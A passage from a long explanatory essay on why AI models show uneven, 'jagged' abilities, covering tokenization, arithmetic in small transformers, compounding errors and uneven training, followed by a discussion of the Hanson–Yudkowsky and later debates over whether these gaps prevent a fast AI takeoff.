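Davis still thought Hofstadter was right on a deeper point about abstraction. Kasparov won his match by stepping back from the play, working out where Deep Blue was weak and exploiting it. Davis argued that a reasoner who can abstract in this way has creative and adaptive powers immeasurably beyond those of one who can't, even if later programs overcame the advantage within chess, which they did. Kasparov's win is therefore weak evidence that abstraction is indispensable for any particular task, though abstraction may still matter a great deal in work whose rules nobody has written down.

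### When a failure shows that an ability is missing

Deep Blue never broke the rule for how bishops move, but it could not state that rule. Whether it had the relevant ability therefore depends on whether the task is to follow the rule or to state it.

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, the internal knowledge and abilities behind a task, from performance, what someone actually does on a given occasion. A tired or distracted speaker makes grammatical mistakes without having lost their knowledge of grammar. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) applies the distinction to language models, drawing on earlier work by Millière and Rathkopf.

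Grzankowski and colleagues examine a common argument that a system with some ability should do well on every kind of task for which that ability is enough, so a failure at one should make us less confident that it has the ability. For example, if a student does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's, the tutor will start to wonder whether the student has memorised the answers. Grzankowski and colleagues accept this reasoning in principle, but only where there is no equally good explanation of the failure that is consistent with the system having the ability.

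A language model may receive the word "strawberry" as three chunks, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", so miscounting the r's is more like poor eyesight than an inability to count. Human errors can also give a misleading picture of what people know. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, people readily answer "two", although the story is about Noah. Early or smaller language models often gave the same answer. The mistake doesn't show that the person or the model lacks the knowledge, because a familiar pattern can trigger an answer before any check of the details. The car-wash question may work like this too, since people usually walk a distance of 50 metres.

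A wrong answer is strong evidence that a model lacks an ability only if models without the ability are much more likely to give one than models with it. Suppose, with invented figures, that models unable to count get a question about the letters in a word wrong 90 per cent of the time, and that models which can count but receive text in chunks rather than letters get it wrong 60 per cent of the time. A wrong answer then multiplies the odds that a model can't count by only 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. Now suppose the question spells the word out letter by letter, and models able to count get it wrong only 3 per cent of the time, while the others still fail 90 per cent of the time. A wrong answer now multiplies the odds by 30. Changing the wording of a question can therefore turn weak evidence into strong evidence.

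If a model makes these errors because it reads text in chunks, they should largely disappear once it sees separate letters. If they don't, the explanation is wrong or incomplete. Someone who answers every such result with a new excuse is no longer making a testable claim.

An intelligence explosion, however, depends on performance. An AI that could design a sound experiment but usually doesn't is not much use as a researcher. Whether an ability is hidden or missing still matters for forecasting, because developers may be able to bring out a hidden ability with better instructions or a different input format, while a missing one may require new training or new ideas.

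### The calculator within reach

Hofstadter considered the obvious remedy for a thinking machine's slow addition, which is to give it a pocket calculator or build one in. He did not expect this to make the whole machine reliable. The calculator would add reliably without thinking, but the part that thinks would still make mistakes, just as a person with a calculator can press the wrong key.

This is a good reason to expect occasional errors, but it doesn't excuse a system that writes 105621 when it has a calculator and good reason to get the sum right. The way a mind works can explain why it adds badly unaided, but failing to use the calculator looks more like the kind of lapse in self-monitoring that would also damage research.

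A rough estimate would not catch Turing's error, since 35,000 plus 71,000 is 106,000, which is close to the wrong answer of 105,621. An old schoolroom check would catch it without a calculator, by adding up the digits of each number and repeating until one digit is left. The two numbers in the sum reduce to 1 and 6, so the total should reduce to 7, but 105,621 reduces to 6.

A defender of the view can reply that knowing when to doubt oneself also depends on how a mind came about. People know they are unreliable at long sums because teachers marked their sums for years. A language model learns largely from text written by people, who find counting the letters in a word trivial. If its picture of its own abilities came from that text, it would have no reason to use a tool for the task. This fits Karpathy's complaint that models have too little knowledge of their own limits.

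The reply suggests extending the sceptic's test of an agent with tools by telling the system beforehand which simple tasks it tends to get wrong. If the errors stop, the system lacked only information about itself, which developers can easily supply. If they continue, neither Hofstadter's baggage nor Moravec's evolutionary history explains them, because both concern the difficulty of doing the sum, which the tool has removed.

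## How trained networks solve hard problems and miss simple ones

Hofstadter and Moravec had to explain why a mind might find sums hard without being able to look inside a mind. Researchers can now train a small neural network only on sums, record which parts of the skill it learns, and examine how it reaches its answers. Most of this work concerns the transformer, the network design behind today's chatbots. A transformer language model writes text one piece at a time. It processes everything written so far, gives every possible next piece a probability, and adds one of the likelier ones. Nobody designed this process for arithmetic, and it can make a sum hard for reasons unrelated to how hard people find it.

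### Tokens in place of letters and digits

A tokenizer cuts text into chunks called tokens, such as "berry", and replaces each one with a number that doesn't show its spelling. To count the r's in a word, the model must have learned its spelling from other text, and people have little reason to write down such counts.

The way a tokenizer splits numbers can also make arithmetic harder. A tokenizer that groups digits in threes from the left splits 1234 into 123 and 4, and 12345 into 123 and 45. The token 123 then stands for 1,230 in the first number and 12,300 in the second, so the network has to work out how long each number is before it can line up the columns.

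The order in which a model writes digits also matters. The sum 5,555 + 4,444 is 9,999, while 5,555 + 4,445 is 10,000, so changing the last digit of the question changes the first digit of the answer. People adding on paper start from the right and have all the carries by the time they reach the left. A model that writes its answer from the left needs the carries before it writes the first digit, so researchers often train small networks on numbers written backwards.

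In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, Tsiokos (2026) measured how much the form of a number can affect a network's accuracy. His small networks had to make a prediction that depended on whether a total was low, middling or high, and he gave them the exact total. When each of the 36 possible totals had its own input, three networks got 0, 0 and 2 of 24,435 boards wrong. When he gave the total as a fraction of the maximum instead, the errors rose to 317, 121 and 10. This may be because a network given fractions must distinguish close values, such as those for 12 and 13, but he did not test that explanation.

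### A fixed amount of work for each token

A transformer passes the text through a stack of layers to produce each token, and the stack is no taller for a hard token than for an easy one. Long multiplication shows why this is awkward. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, write the school method as follows. Number the digits of the factors *a* and *b* from the right, starting at zero. For column *k* of the answer, add up the products of digits that belong there, plus the carry *r* from the column before:

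totalₖ = Σ aᵢbⱼ (over all i + j = k) + rₖ₋₁

The digit to write is the remainder when this total is divided by 10, and the new carry is the number of whole tens in it. For 983 × 43 the columns work out like this:

| Column | Partial products | Carry in | Total | Digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 3×3 = 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Tens | 3×4 + 8×3 = 36 | 0 | 36 | 6 | 3 |
| Hundreds | 8×4 + 9×3 = 59 | 3 | 62 | 2 | 6 |
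| Thousands | 9×4 = 36 | 6 | 42 | 2 | 4 |
| Ten thousands | none | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The answer is 42,269. Each line is easy but depends on the carry from the line above. A model that answers without writing out its working must do all these steps within the layers available for each digit. If it writes them out, it gets another pass through the layers for every token and can read its earlier results from the text.

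The written steps have to be small enough, though. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) shows a very small transformer attempting this same multiplication. The model correctly formed the partial products, such as 900 × 40 = 36,000 and 80 × 40 = 3,200. The format then required it to add all the products, as many as nine in some problems, in a single step, which it failed to do. Models trained this way scored zero on complete multiplications. Writing a running total after each product would have replaced the one large addition with several small ones. With a calculator, the model would only have to copy the numbers correctly.

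Bai and colleagues found that the limit often lies in training rather than in what a transformer can compute. They trained small two-layer transformers from scratch on four-digit by four-digit multiplication. One was trained on 80,800 problems with their answers, and got about 81 per cent of individual digits right but only about 1 per cent of whole answers. Another, with the same design, was at first trained on the written working as well. The researchers then removed eight tokens of working in each round of training, until only the question and answer were left. That network got all 1,000 test problems right without writing any working.

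Two layers are therefore enough, and ordinary training fails to find the solution. A twelve-layer network trained in the ordinary way did no better than the two-layer one. (Size isn't irrelevant, since Bai and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a model with two billion parameters, or adjustable numbers, reached 95 per cent.)

In the successful network, attention heads, the parts of a transformer that fetch information from earlier tokens, pick out one digit from each factor, and the network stores the product of the two digits for later use. When it needs an answer digit, heads in the second layer fetch the stored products for that column from earlier positions in the text. Bai and colleagues could read the column total from this network's internal state with a simple linear formula. The same formula worked much less well on the network that failed.

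The failed network learned the two rightmost digits of the answer and the leftmost one almost immediately, then the third from the right, but it never learned the four in the middle. The units digit depends on only one partial product, while the fourth digit from the right depends on ten. Presumably the leftmost digit is easy because the leading digits of the factors are usually enough to predict it. The network had reached a point where no small change improved the middle digits. When the researchers also trained it to predict each column's total, it got 99 per cent of answers right, again without written working.

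Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, goes further and argues that multiplication has no long chains of dependence. He arranges the products of binary digits in a grid, and a network with 321 parameters repeatedly updates every cell using only the cell's neighbours. Values slide diagonally into one column, where carries pass from cell to cell. After training on numbers of up to six binary digits, the network multiplied numbers of 4,096 binary digits without a mistake. A transformer given the same grid learned to perform a single update perfectly but could not repeat it reliably.

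Wei's result is less impressive than it appears, because the starting grid already contains the partial products and the training data include the correct next state at every step. His network learned to carry out a method that he had supplied. It also needed over 4,000 updates for the longest numbers, so it had time in proportion to the length of the problem, which a transformer answering at once does not. But the experiment does support the general claim that difficulty depends on both the task and the machine, since one small network easily does multiplication that another network twenty times its size cannot do.

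### What is inside a network that adds

Large language models can add short numbers without writing out steps. Kantamneni and Tegmark found in a 2025 study, cited by Bai and colleagues, that these models use trigonometry to do it. The method is like adding 7 and 8 on a clock face with ten marks, where the hand moves seven marks from 0 and then eight more. It stops at 5, the correct units digit, but nothing has recorded the carry.

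The successful multiplication network has a similar geometry. It places the ten digits at the corners of two stacked pentagons, one for the even digits and one for the odd. A digit's position on its pentagon gives its remainder on division by five, which identifies the digit once you know whether it is even or odd. For example, 7 is the only odd digit that leaves a remainder of 2. Bai and colleagues found no obvious pattern of this kind in the network that failed.

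*Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) summarises work by Nikankin and colleagues, who found that large language models solved arithmetic problems with many heuristics, each covering a certain range of inputs. No part of the network was devoted to passing carries. A collection of such heuristics can get the great majority of sums right but fail on one that falls between ranges, even though no person would find it harder than the rest.

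Networks also don't learn arithmetic in the order schools teach it. To compare two numbers, a child first looks at the leading digits and moves on to the next pair only if they are equal, so 7291 against 4813 is easier than 6183 against 6189. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026), a study of transformers trained on arithmetic, reports that the networks got better at comparing close and distant numbers at the same time. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) finds that transformers learn the separate digits of an answer semi-independently. A child who gets the hard digits right can nearly always do the easy ones, because the same procedure produces both, but this need not hold for a network that has learned each digit in a different way.

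### Small errors over many steps

A model that nearly always gets a simple step right can still fail at a long series of them. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and nobody corrects mistakes, all *t* steps succeed with probability *pᵗ*. At 99 per cent per step, a series of 100 steps succeeds about 37 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.366). At 99.9 per cent per step, a series of 1,000 steps succeeds about as often.

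Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to give the longest task that a model completes with a chosen success rate *s*:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

With *s* at one-half, H is about 69 steps at 99 per cent accuracy, 693 at 99.9 per cent and 6,931 at 99.99 per cent. Models with the last two accuracies would score almost the same on a test of single steps, but the more accurate one can manage tasks ten times as long. People who judge progress by short questions may therefore think it has stalled when it has not.

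Correcting mistakes helps a great deal, as in the earlier example of a 200-step project, but a check can also spoil correct work. If each step has a 99 per cent chance of being right, a check that corrects nine in ten errors raises the chance of completing 100 steps from 37 to 90 per cent. If the check also wrongly changes one correct step in 200, the chance rises only to 55 per cent. The benefit of checking therefore depends as much on how rarely it spoils correct steps as on how many errors it catches.

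Sinha and colleagues tested how well models carry out simple steps that require no planning or knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. Each turn, the model received a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But when they had to answer without written reasoning, even Qwen3-32B, the best of a group of open models, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

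Earlier errors also made later ones more likely. Accuracy on each turn fell as the task went on, partly because the text grew longer. To test whether past mistakes contributed too, the researchers rewrote the record of the model's earlier answers to contain anywhere from no errors to many. The more errors the record contained, the worse the model did at turn 100. A language model continues text in the same manner as what came before, and a record full of wrong totals resembles the work of someone who gets totals wrong. Larger models handled long texts better but remained vulnerable to their own mistakes, and instructing them to check each answer did not fully fix this.

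Models trained to reason at length before answering were just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong, perhaps because they worked out each turn afresh. Reasoning also let models complete longer tasks in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 without written reasoning could not complete four additions in one turn, while its reasoning counterpart, R1, completed over 100. At a required accuracy of 80 per cent, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If GPT-5's steps were independent, its result would imply about one error in every 10,000 steps.

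These models are now more than a year old, but the experiment is still useful because it separates carrying out a plan from making one. Most of the early failures it recorded disappeared once a model could reason first. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment has limits as a guide to research. A model can add a list of numbers in any order, so the task does not require a long chain of steps that each depend on the last. Real projects also offer many possible actions at each step, and some mistakes in them are easy to undo.

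### The pull of familiar text

A model trained to predict text learns what usually comes next, so when its working leaves the answer in doubt, it favours the more common candidate. Suppose a model has half-decoded a scrambled word, and the evidence favours a rare word over a common one by three to one. If the common word appears 100 times as often in text, it is still more likely to be right, by about 33 to one. Once the model has decoded every letter, the evidence may favour the rare word by a million to one, and the difference in frequency no longer changes the answer. The bias towards common answers is therefore strongest when a model answers quickly.

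McCoy and colleagues showed the effect in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) by asking OpenAI's GPT-4 to decode messages in a simple cipher that shifts every letter by a fixed number of places. GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of them when the message was a likely sequence of words, but only 13 per cent when it was an unlikely one, though the procedure is the same. In 2024 the group repeated its tests on o1, an early OpenAI model trained to reason before answering. o1 did much better overall, but was still more accurate, and needed less reasoning, when the answer was likely text.

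Reasoning helps less when a familiar pattern leads the model to misread the problem. In *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, Song, Han and Goodman (2026) survey studies in which models keep following a learned pattern after the situation has changed. Some of the researchers they cite blame the training objective, which rewards completing familiar patterns over deliberate thought. The wrong answers to the car-wash question may have the same cause.

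The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes a more recent example. In 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation analysed 160 attempts by two reasoning models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, at ARC-AGI-3, a set of small computer games that come without instructions. The models repeatedly mistook an unfamiliar game for a well-known one such as Tetris or Frogger. GPT-5.5 decided that a game about combinations of keys might be Breakout, in which a ball knocks out bricks, and played accordingly. Its reasoning was of little use because it started from the wrong game. Newer systems have scored far higher on these games, so the error doesn't look permanent, but we can't tell from the scores alone whether this tendency has weakened or developers have trained the models on more kinds of game.

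### Where training effort goes

Training improves a network most at the tasks that its training data and targets reward most often. Text about popular subjects is plentiful. After a model has learned from text, developers have it attempt problems and reinforce the attempts that succeed. This is easiest when a program can mark the answer, as in mathematics and coding. It is harder to write an automatically marked exercise that teaches a model to notice that a car must come to the car wash, and until recently nobody had a reason to try.

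Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, attempt a formal theory of this. Let *Cᵢ* be a network's performance on ability *i*, and let *g* be the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the network would increase its training error fastest. Training moves the network a short distance η the opposite way, so the ability changes by approximately

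ΔCᵢ ≈ −η⟨∇Cᵢ, g⟩

The angle brackets measure how far two directions agree. Here they compare the gradient with the direction that would improve ability *i* fastest. Shu and Wei define the ability's share of the "optimization energy" as

Eᵢ = |⟨∇Cᵢ, g⟩| / Σⱼ |⟨∇Cⱼ, g⟩|

The shares add up to one. They define jaggedness as the variance of the total gains across abilities. In their main theorem, they claim that if the shares remain concentrated on a few abilities, jaggedness must exceed a certain amount, apart from small errors.

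The theory assumes that no training step harms any of the abilities under study, which excludes forgetting. It also assumes that the gain from a unit of effort always lies between two fixed limits. For a single step, the conclusion is close to true by definition, because an ability's share is its portion of the total gain.

The proof has a gap when there are several steps. It sets a minimum on each ability's gain, then wrongly treats this as a minimum on the differences between gains. Suppose the first step splits one unit of effort 0.9 to 0.1 between two abilities and yields one point per unit. The second step splits another unit 0.3 to 0.7 and yields two points per unit. Both abilities gain 1.5 points, although the first received 1.2 units of effort and the second 0.8. The conclusion does hold in the extreme case where one ability receives almost all the effort.

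The account of neglected abilities is more useful. Suppose a network trains mostly on short-range prediction, with a small weight ε on some longer-range skill. If short-range prediction improves that skill by at most δ per unit of training, and the longer-range part improves it by at most *M* before weighting, then the skill gains at most δ + ε*M* per unit. With δ and ε at 0.01 and *M* at 1, that limit is 0.02. An ability that gains a full point per unit from the main target improves fifty times as fast as that.

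Shu and Wei also prove that a fixed budget forces trade-offs between abilities, unless the abilities overlap so that effort spent on one improves another. This resembles mutualism in child development, where growing abilities are supposed to strengthen each other. Experiments would be needed to find out how much overlap large models have, and Shu and Wei report none.

Shu and Wei's account predicts that adding a training target should improve a neglected ability. The multiplication network did improve, from about 1 to 99 per cent, when Bai and colleagues added the column totals as a target. Without that target, however, the middle digits were the only ones still being corrected late in training, and they did not improve, so neglect was not the problem. Under Shu and Wei's definition, those digits received no energy because they made no gain. Their measure therefore cannot distinguish an ability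 that training didn't correct from one that it corrected without success.

### A network that learns part of a simpler skill

Nobody knows exactly which simple skills a hard task requires in a large model, but Tsiokos built a task in which this is known. Four numbers arrive in turn, and each goes into one of five slots. The simpler skill is to add up the numbers in each slot. The harder skill is to predict the next board, which requires only the total in slot 1. Measured in twelfths, a total of 12 or less makes that board low, 24 or more makes it high, and anything between makes it neutral.

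A hidden switch starts in the off position. A high board turns it on, a low board turns it off, and a neutral board leaves it alone. While the switch is off, the next board is low, neutral or high with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. While it is on, the probabilities are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. A good predictor therefore needs the current total in slot 1 and a memory of earlier boards, because the right prediction after a neutral board depends on the boards that came before it.

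Tsiokos trained small recurrent networks, which carry a memory forward from one board to the next, on the prediction alone. He then fitted a linear reader to their internal state to see which totals he could recover. For slot 1, the reader succeeded on 97 to 98 per cent of boards, up from 26 to 37 per cent before training. For the four slots that the prediction ignores, its success rate fell from 24 to 37 per cent before training to 5 to 10 per cent after. A more flexible reader still recovered those totals 38 per cent of the time, so the network had not erased them, only made them harder to recover. When he changed the task so that any of the five slots might matter, the linear reader recovered all five totals on 88 to 95 per cent of boards.

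On average, the prediction error was at least 45 times smaller than that of a predictor that sees the board perfectly but ignores history. On specially constructed histories, the worst error was about 0.25, measured as half the sum of the absolute differences between predicted and true probabilities. The true probabilities under the switch's two settings differ by exactly 0.25 on this measure, so an error of this size is as bad as having the switch the wrong way round. In a later set of three networks, Tsiokos checked every possible board. The networks misread 58, 328 and 87 boards, nearly all with a slot-1 total right next to one of the cutoffs.

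Tsiokos also trained networks to report the totals correctly while making predictions. This did not help, because the part that made predictions had no access to the reported totals. Connecting the two reduced the misreadings by a factor of 1.3 to 17. Networks could also lose the skill with further training. Tsiokos started with a network that correctly added up all 1,555 possible sequences of numbers in a slot, then trained it on prediction alone. After one training step, the three runs got only 393, 5 and 518 sequences right. In an earlier experiment, training on the totals and the prediction together had largely prevented this loss.

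The networks have only about 40,000 parameters, Tsiokos ran each condition three times, and some of his comparisons change several things at once. He designed the task to fit his own broader theory, but the measurements don't depend on that theory. Even the networks that received exact totals sometimes failed, for reasons he could not identify. A large language model may not behave the same way.

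Still, the experiment bears on the strongest version of the argument for general ability, that research uses most of the parts of the mind that arithmetic uses. In Tsiokos's task, the harder skill includes part of the simpler one. The networks learned that part well enough for most purposes, but training didn't reward learning the rest. If large models are similar, training a system to do AI research would teach it only as much arithmetic as research rewards, which might leave out much of what a school exam covers.

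### The fifteen-puzzle

In the 15-puzzle, a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid with one empty square until the tiles are in order. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a small language model from scratch to solve this puzzle. He wrote each puzzle as a sentence with 16 tokens for the starting board, one for each tile that moves, and a full stop when the puzzle is solved. A conventional program solved a million random boards, and the model learned from these solutions to predict the next token.

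It then solved 2,998 of 3,000 new boards, using the program's exact moves on 2,996 of them. It could not have memorised them, since the puzzle has over ten trillion arrangements and the model had seen a million. When Bhatia gave it a board one move from completion, it made a few unnecessary moves and tried to slide a tile that could not move. It failed in the same way on a board that was already solved. It had assigned its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97 per cent, so checking its confidence would not have revealed the mistakes.

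Only about one in three million random boards can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, so a million training puzzles would probably include none. Every solution still passes through a board one move from the end, and the model had learned to make that last move, but only at the end of a long sentence. When the same position came at the beginning, the model followed the pattern of every sentence it had seen, in which a long series of moves comes next.

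Bhatia's model failed because its training data didn't cover easy boards, and the obvious remedy would be to add them. Training on hard boards did not prepare the model for easy ones, contrary to the usual expectation. A person who practices on hard puzzles can generally solve easy ones too, because they have learned the puzzle's goal, whereas the model learned to imitate a solver on the kind of board a solver usually gets.

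Large language models trained on general text have different strengths and weaknesses. Schepanowski and Ling (2025) tested four of them, without tools, on the 8-puzzle, a smaller version with eight tiles. Even when a separate program listed the legal moves, none solved a single puzzle. A conventional search program solves both easy and hard boards, and a model that can write and run code could use one.

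Bhatia's result probably carries over partly to everyday questions, because people write about problems that gave them trouble. A task that everyone finds obvious can be as rare in writing as a nearly solved board is among random boards, so models trained on that writing may learn from few examples of it.

### Which causes tools and reasoning remove

Splitting text into tokens and doing a fixed amount of work per token explain many of the failures on Karpathy's list and most failures at long sums. Both problems are easy to remedy by using tools or writing out the steps, so they give no reason to expect a system that can run AI research to do sums badly, as long as it recognises when to use these remedies.

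Compounding errors are harder to remove. Sinha and colleagues found that a mistake no longer makes reasoning models more likely to make further mistakes, and a calculator makes the arithmetical steps nearly perfect. But many steps in a long project are judgements for which no such tool exists, and a longer project requires a lower error rate per step. Checking can lower the rate enough only if the checker is good at that kind of step.

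The pull of familiar text and the uneven allocation of training are the causes most likely to persist. A tool correctly answers whatever question the model gives it, so it can't help a model that has misread the original question. Longer reasoning helps if it leads the model to reread the question, but hardly helps if the model builds on its first reading. Developers can train a model on any failure they have noticed, as Bhatia could with easy boards, but not on failures nobody has noticed. Tsiokos's experiment also raises the possibility that training on something else will undo an earlier repair.

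The cause of a model's errors can persist even after particular errors are fixed. The question about walking to the car wash may already be in some developer's training data, while the model still fails an equally easy question that nobody has asked before. Someone who tracks a list of a model's known mistakes may therefore see all of them disappear and still not know whether the model will get the next simple question right.

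## The case that uneven ability prevents a fast takeoff

An AI that does most research tasks very well but occasionally misreads a problem needs someone to catch its mistakes. If a person does the checking, that part of the work still goes at human speed. Critics of a fast takeoff expect gaps like this to keep the whole process slow, for three reasons. Hanson argues that intelligence has so many parts that no single discovery could improve it quickly. Others argue that AI abilities reach the human level at different times, which spreads out the change they cause. The third and most mathematically developed argument is that research can go no faster than its slowest necessary task allows.

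### Many parts and no one place to improve them

In 2008 Hanson asked the readers of his blog to imagine a company called UberTool, whose tools are unusually good for making better tools. UberTool uses each generation of tools to build the next, and keeps its improvements secret until it can undercut most of the world's industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. He observed that tools help to improve other tools all the time, but that such bursts of improvement usually run out quickly, and no more than three in history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects his debate with Yudkowsky on the subject.

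The engineer Douglas Engelbart's team came closest to being a real UberTool. In 1962 he proposed using computers to build a set of tools that would improve one another, and in 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. If self-improvement took only a few big insights, he had them decades early. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. The team's tools had not made it radically productive, even at improving those tools. Hanson attributes this to a tool also needing thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

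Yudkowsky attributed the difference to "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thought this explained why human brains succeeded and Engelbart failed. Presumably he meant that a mouse speeds up an engineer's editing but not the engineer's thinking, whereas an AI could improve the thinking itself. Hanson was not convinced that AIs had a greater cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

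Hanson set out the argument more fully in 2014 on his blog, Overcoming Bias, after reading Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He treats intelligence as just the ability to do mental tasks, averaged over many tasks. Each task draws on many of the brain's modules, which he notes would produce a general factor even if the modules varied independently, as Thomson's dice did. Performing well across a wide range of tasks probably requires thousands of good modules. If 1,000 modules matter equally, doubling the quality of one raises the average by only 0.1 per cent, so "there's no one place to improve it". He compares hoping to find such a place to the mistake of someone in the year 1000 who hears that industry is coming and imagines a blacksmith forging it in his shop.

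Hanson argued against one kind of fast takeoff, a local explosion, in which a single project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources goes within weeks from losing to one person with ordinary tools to taking over the world. To do that, the project would have to improve software faster than everyone else put together, even though everyone else also uses software to write software. He accepted that smarter machines might greatly speed up the whole economy. If every leading company's systems took off together in six months, he would have been right that the explosion wouldn't be local, but the takeoff would still have been fast.

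The direct reply to Hanson is that some innovations improve many abilities at once. He conceded that a system's architecture, its overall design, sometimes has wide effects. But in his nine years as an AI researcher, which ended about 1994, he had never seen a choice of architecture make a huge difference compared with other reasonable choices. Since then, deep learning has transformed computer vision, and the transformer, an architecture introduced in 2017 for translation, has become the basis of systems that also write code and solve olympiad problems. A single change to a trained network's size, data or method of learning can affect almost everything it does.

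DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, presented in 2017, learned by playing against itself, with no human games to study. Within days it was stronger than the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. It didn't need the insights people had accumulated over centuries, and Yudkowsky counted this in favour of his side of the debate. But Go, like chess, is a closed game, and AlphaGo Zero's skill didn't extend to anything outside it.

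A reader of Hanson's essay offered older examples, including Malcolm McLean, who reorganised trade by making the container the unit of transport, though he invented neither ships nor trucks. Reorganisation can achieve a lot without better parts, but ports took decades to acquire the cranes, docks and rail links that containers required. Hanson could reasonably count those among his thousands of small insights.

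Hanson's premise about resources is also dated. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who is sceptical of a fast takeoff, writes in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* that two or perhaps three laboratories are consolidating into an oligopoly with the best models and the money to build the next ones. Hanson had in mind a project about as large as those that built the first nuclear weapons and rockets. He also thought in 2014 that people were bad at making software that makes software, and that machines might rival human abilities "in centuries".

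General innovations weaken Hanson's argument against one project pulling ahead, but they do less damage to his view of intelligence. Bhatia's puzzle-solver and Tsiokos's small networks had a general method of learning, yet they learned only the parts of a skill that their training covered. A better method may raise nearly every ability without narrowing the gaps between them, and the other two arguments depend only on those gaps.

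### Abilities that arrive at different times

Good's ultraintelligent machine and Yudkowsky's reactor both suggest a threshold at which AI becomes able to improve itself and progress becomes fast. If abilities arrive separately, there may be no such threshold. An AI that can complete a line of code helps its developers a little, and one that can find a bug or run a small experiment helps them more. AI systems will do a growing share of AI research long before any one system can do all of it. On this view, which is close to the gradual one associated with Christiano, AI will speed up research slightly before it speeds it up a lot.

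Competition strengthens the argument. When many companies can sell each partial improvement, they have reason to make it as soon as they can, so easy gains are unlikely to accumulate until one system makes them all at once. Go was a poor guide in this respect because hardly anyone made money from slightly better Go programs.

The argument depends on the gaps between abilities lasting, and some people think they won't. In her talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner, who works on AI policy at Georgetown University, says people often respond to any list of AI's weaknesses by arguing that they will persist "only until we can automate AI R&D", after which AI will do whatever research is needed to fix them. She doesn't call this obviously wrong, but she gives several reasons to expect unevenness to continue.

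One reason for uneven ability is that developers can check answers automatically in some fields and not in others. The other reasons concern the setting in which a system works. A programmer can give a model an entire code base, but the information needed for other jobs is not all written down. One of Toner's colleagues manages research grants through awkward university websites with partly outdated guidance, and has to know whom to email, whom to telephone and who can grant an exception. Some settings are also hostile. No one wants a scientist's AI assistant to fail, while a military system faces an enemy that has reason to trick it. And some jobs that look purely mental depend on physical experience. Toner's husband is a chemist whose research involves building parts that don't quite work and finding out why. A senior colleague could advise him over a video call, but only because that colleague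 had spent decades in laboratories.

These are better reasons to expect uneven effects across the economy than to expect slow AI research, because much of that research consists of code and experiments on computers. Toner does not claim otherwise. She says continued unevenness is consistent with severe short-run disruption and with machines that eventually surpass people at most or all things. She advises paying more attention to the order in which abilities arrive, the intervals between them, and how far each one can be scaled up.

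Even if the gaps last, change that is spread out can still be fast. A process whose speed doubles every six months has no threshold, but after five years it runs about 1,000 times as fast as at the start. Without a sudden jump, people get some warning, but how much depends on the growth rate, which unevenness alone does not determine.

Uneven abilities also make it unclear when a takeoff begins, because a system that is far above people at mathematics and below them at visual puzzles has no single level of ability. A system might have ten abilities, spaced one human standard deviation apart, all improving by one standard deviation a year. When the weakest reaches the human average, the strongest is already nine standard deviations above it, and the mean is 4.5 above. Two observers could agree on all of this and still disagree about the takeoff's speed. One who dates the takeoff from when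 the first ability passes the human level will say it lasted nine years or more, while one who waits until the system matches people at everything will find it already superhuman at nearly everything, with hardly any takeoff left.

A better reply for the threshold view than the one about definitions is that abilities may share a cause and so arrive together. The changes in our ancestors' brains gave us both astronomy and biochemistry, although natural selection favoured neither. If many of an AI's remaining failures come from one missing ability, perhaps the ability to notice when a plan has gone wrong, then adding it could fix them at about the same time. The argument that change will be spread out depends on there being no such common cause left to find.

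### The slowest necessary task

Lambert's essay contains the most practical version of the argument from bottlenecks. He agrees that models are becoming central to developing new models, and he expected rapid progress in 2026. But he thinks an intelligence explosion requires a closed loop of models developing models, bigger gains from each generation than from the last, and too little friction to offset those gains. He expects friction to offset them, so that progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

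Part of the friction arises because AI agents can automate only a narrow range of work. They are good at lowering a single number, such as a model's error on a test set, but a better score does not always make a model more useful to its users. The best human researchers make many ideas work together. Lambert estimates that over 90 per cent of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance. He has seen similar hopes fail. When he was a doctoral student, the field of AutoML was supposed to find new network designs automatically, but it never changed his job.

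There is also a limit to how many agents a company can usefully employ. A researcher gains a great deal from three or four agents, and some can keep 30 or 40 busy, but few people could think of 300 tasks a day. The agents are also similar, so they tend to have the same ideas. If each attempt at a problem independently has a 10 per cent chance of success, at least one of ten attempts will succeed about 65 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65), and after about 50 attempts, another adds almost nothing. If the agents also share a blind spot that covers half of all problems, they will solve at most half, however many agents there are.

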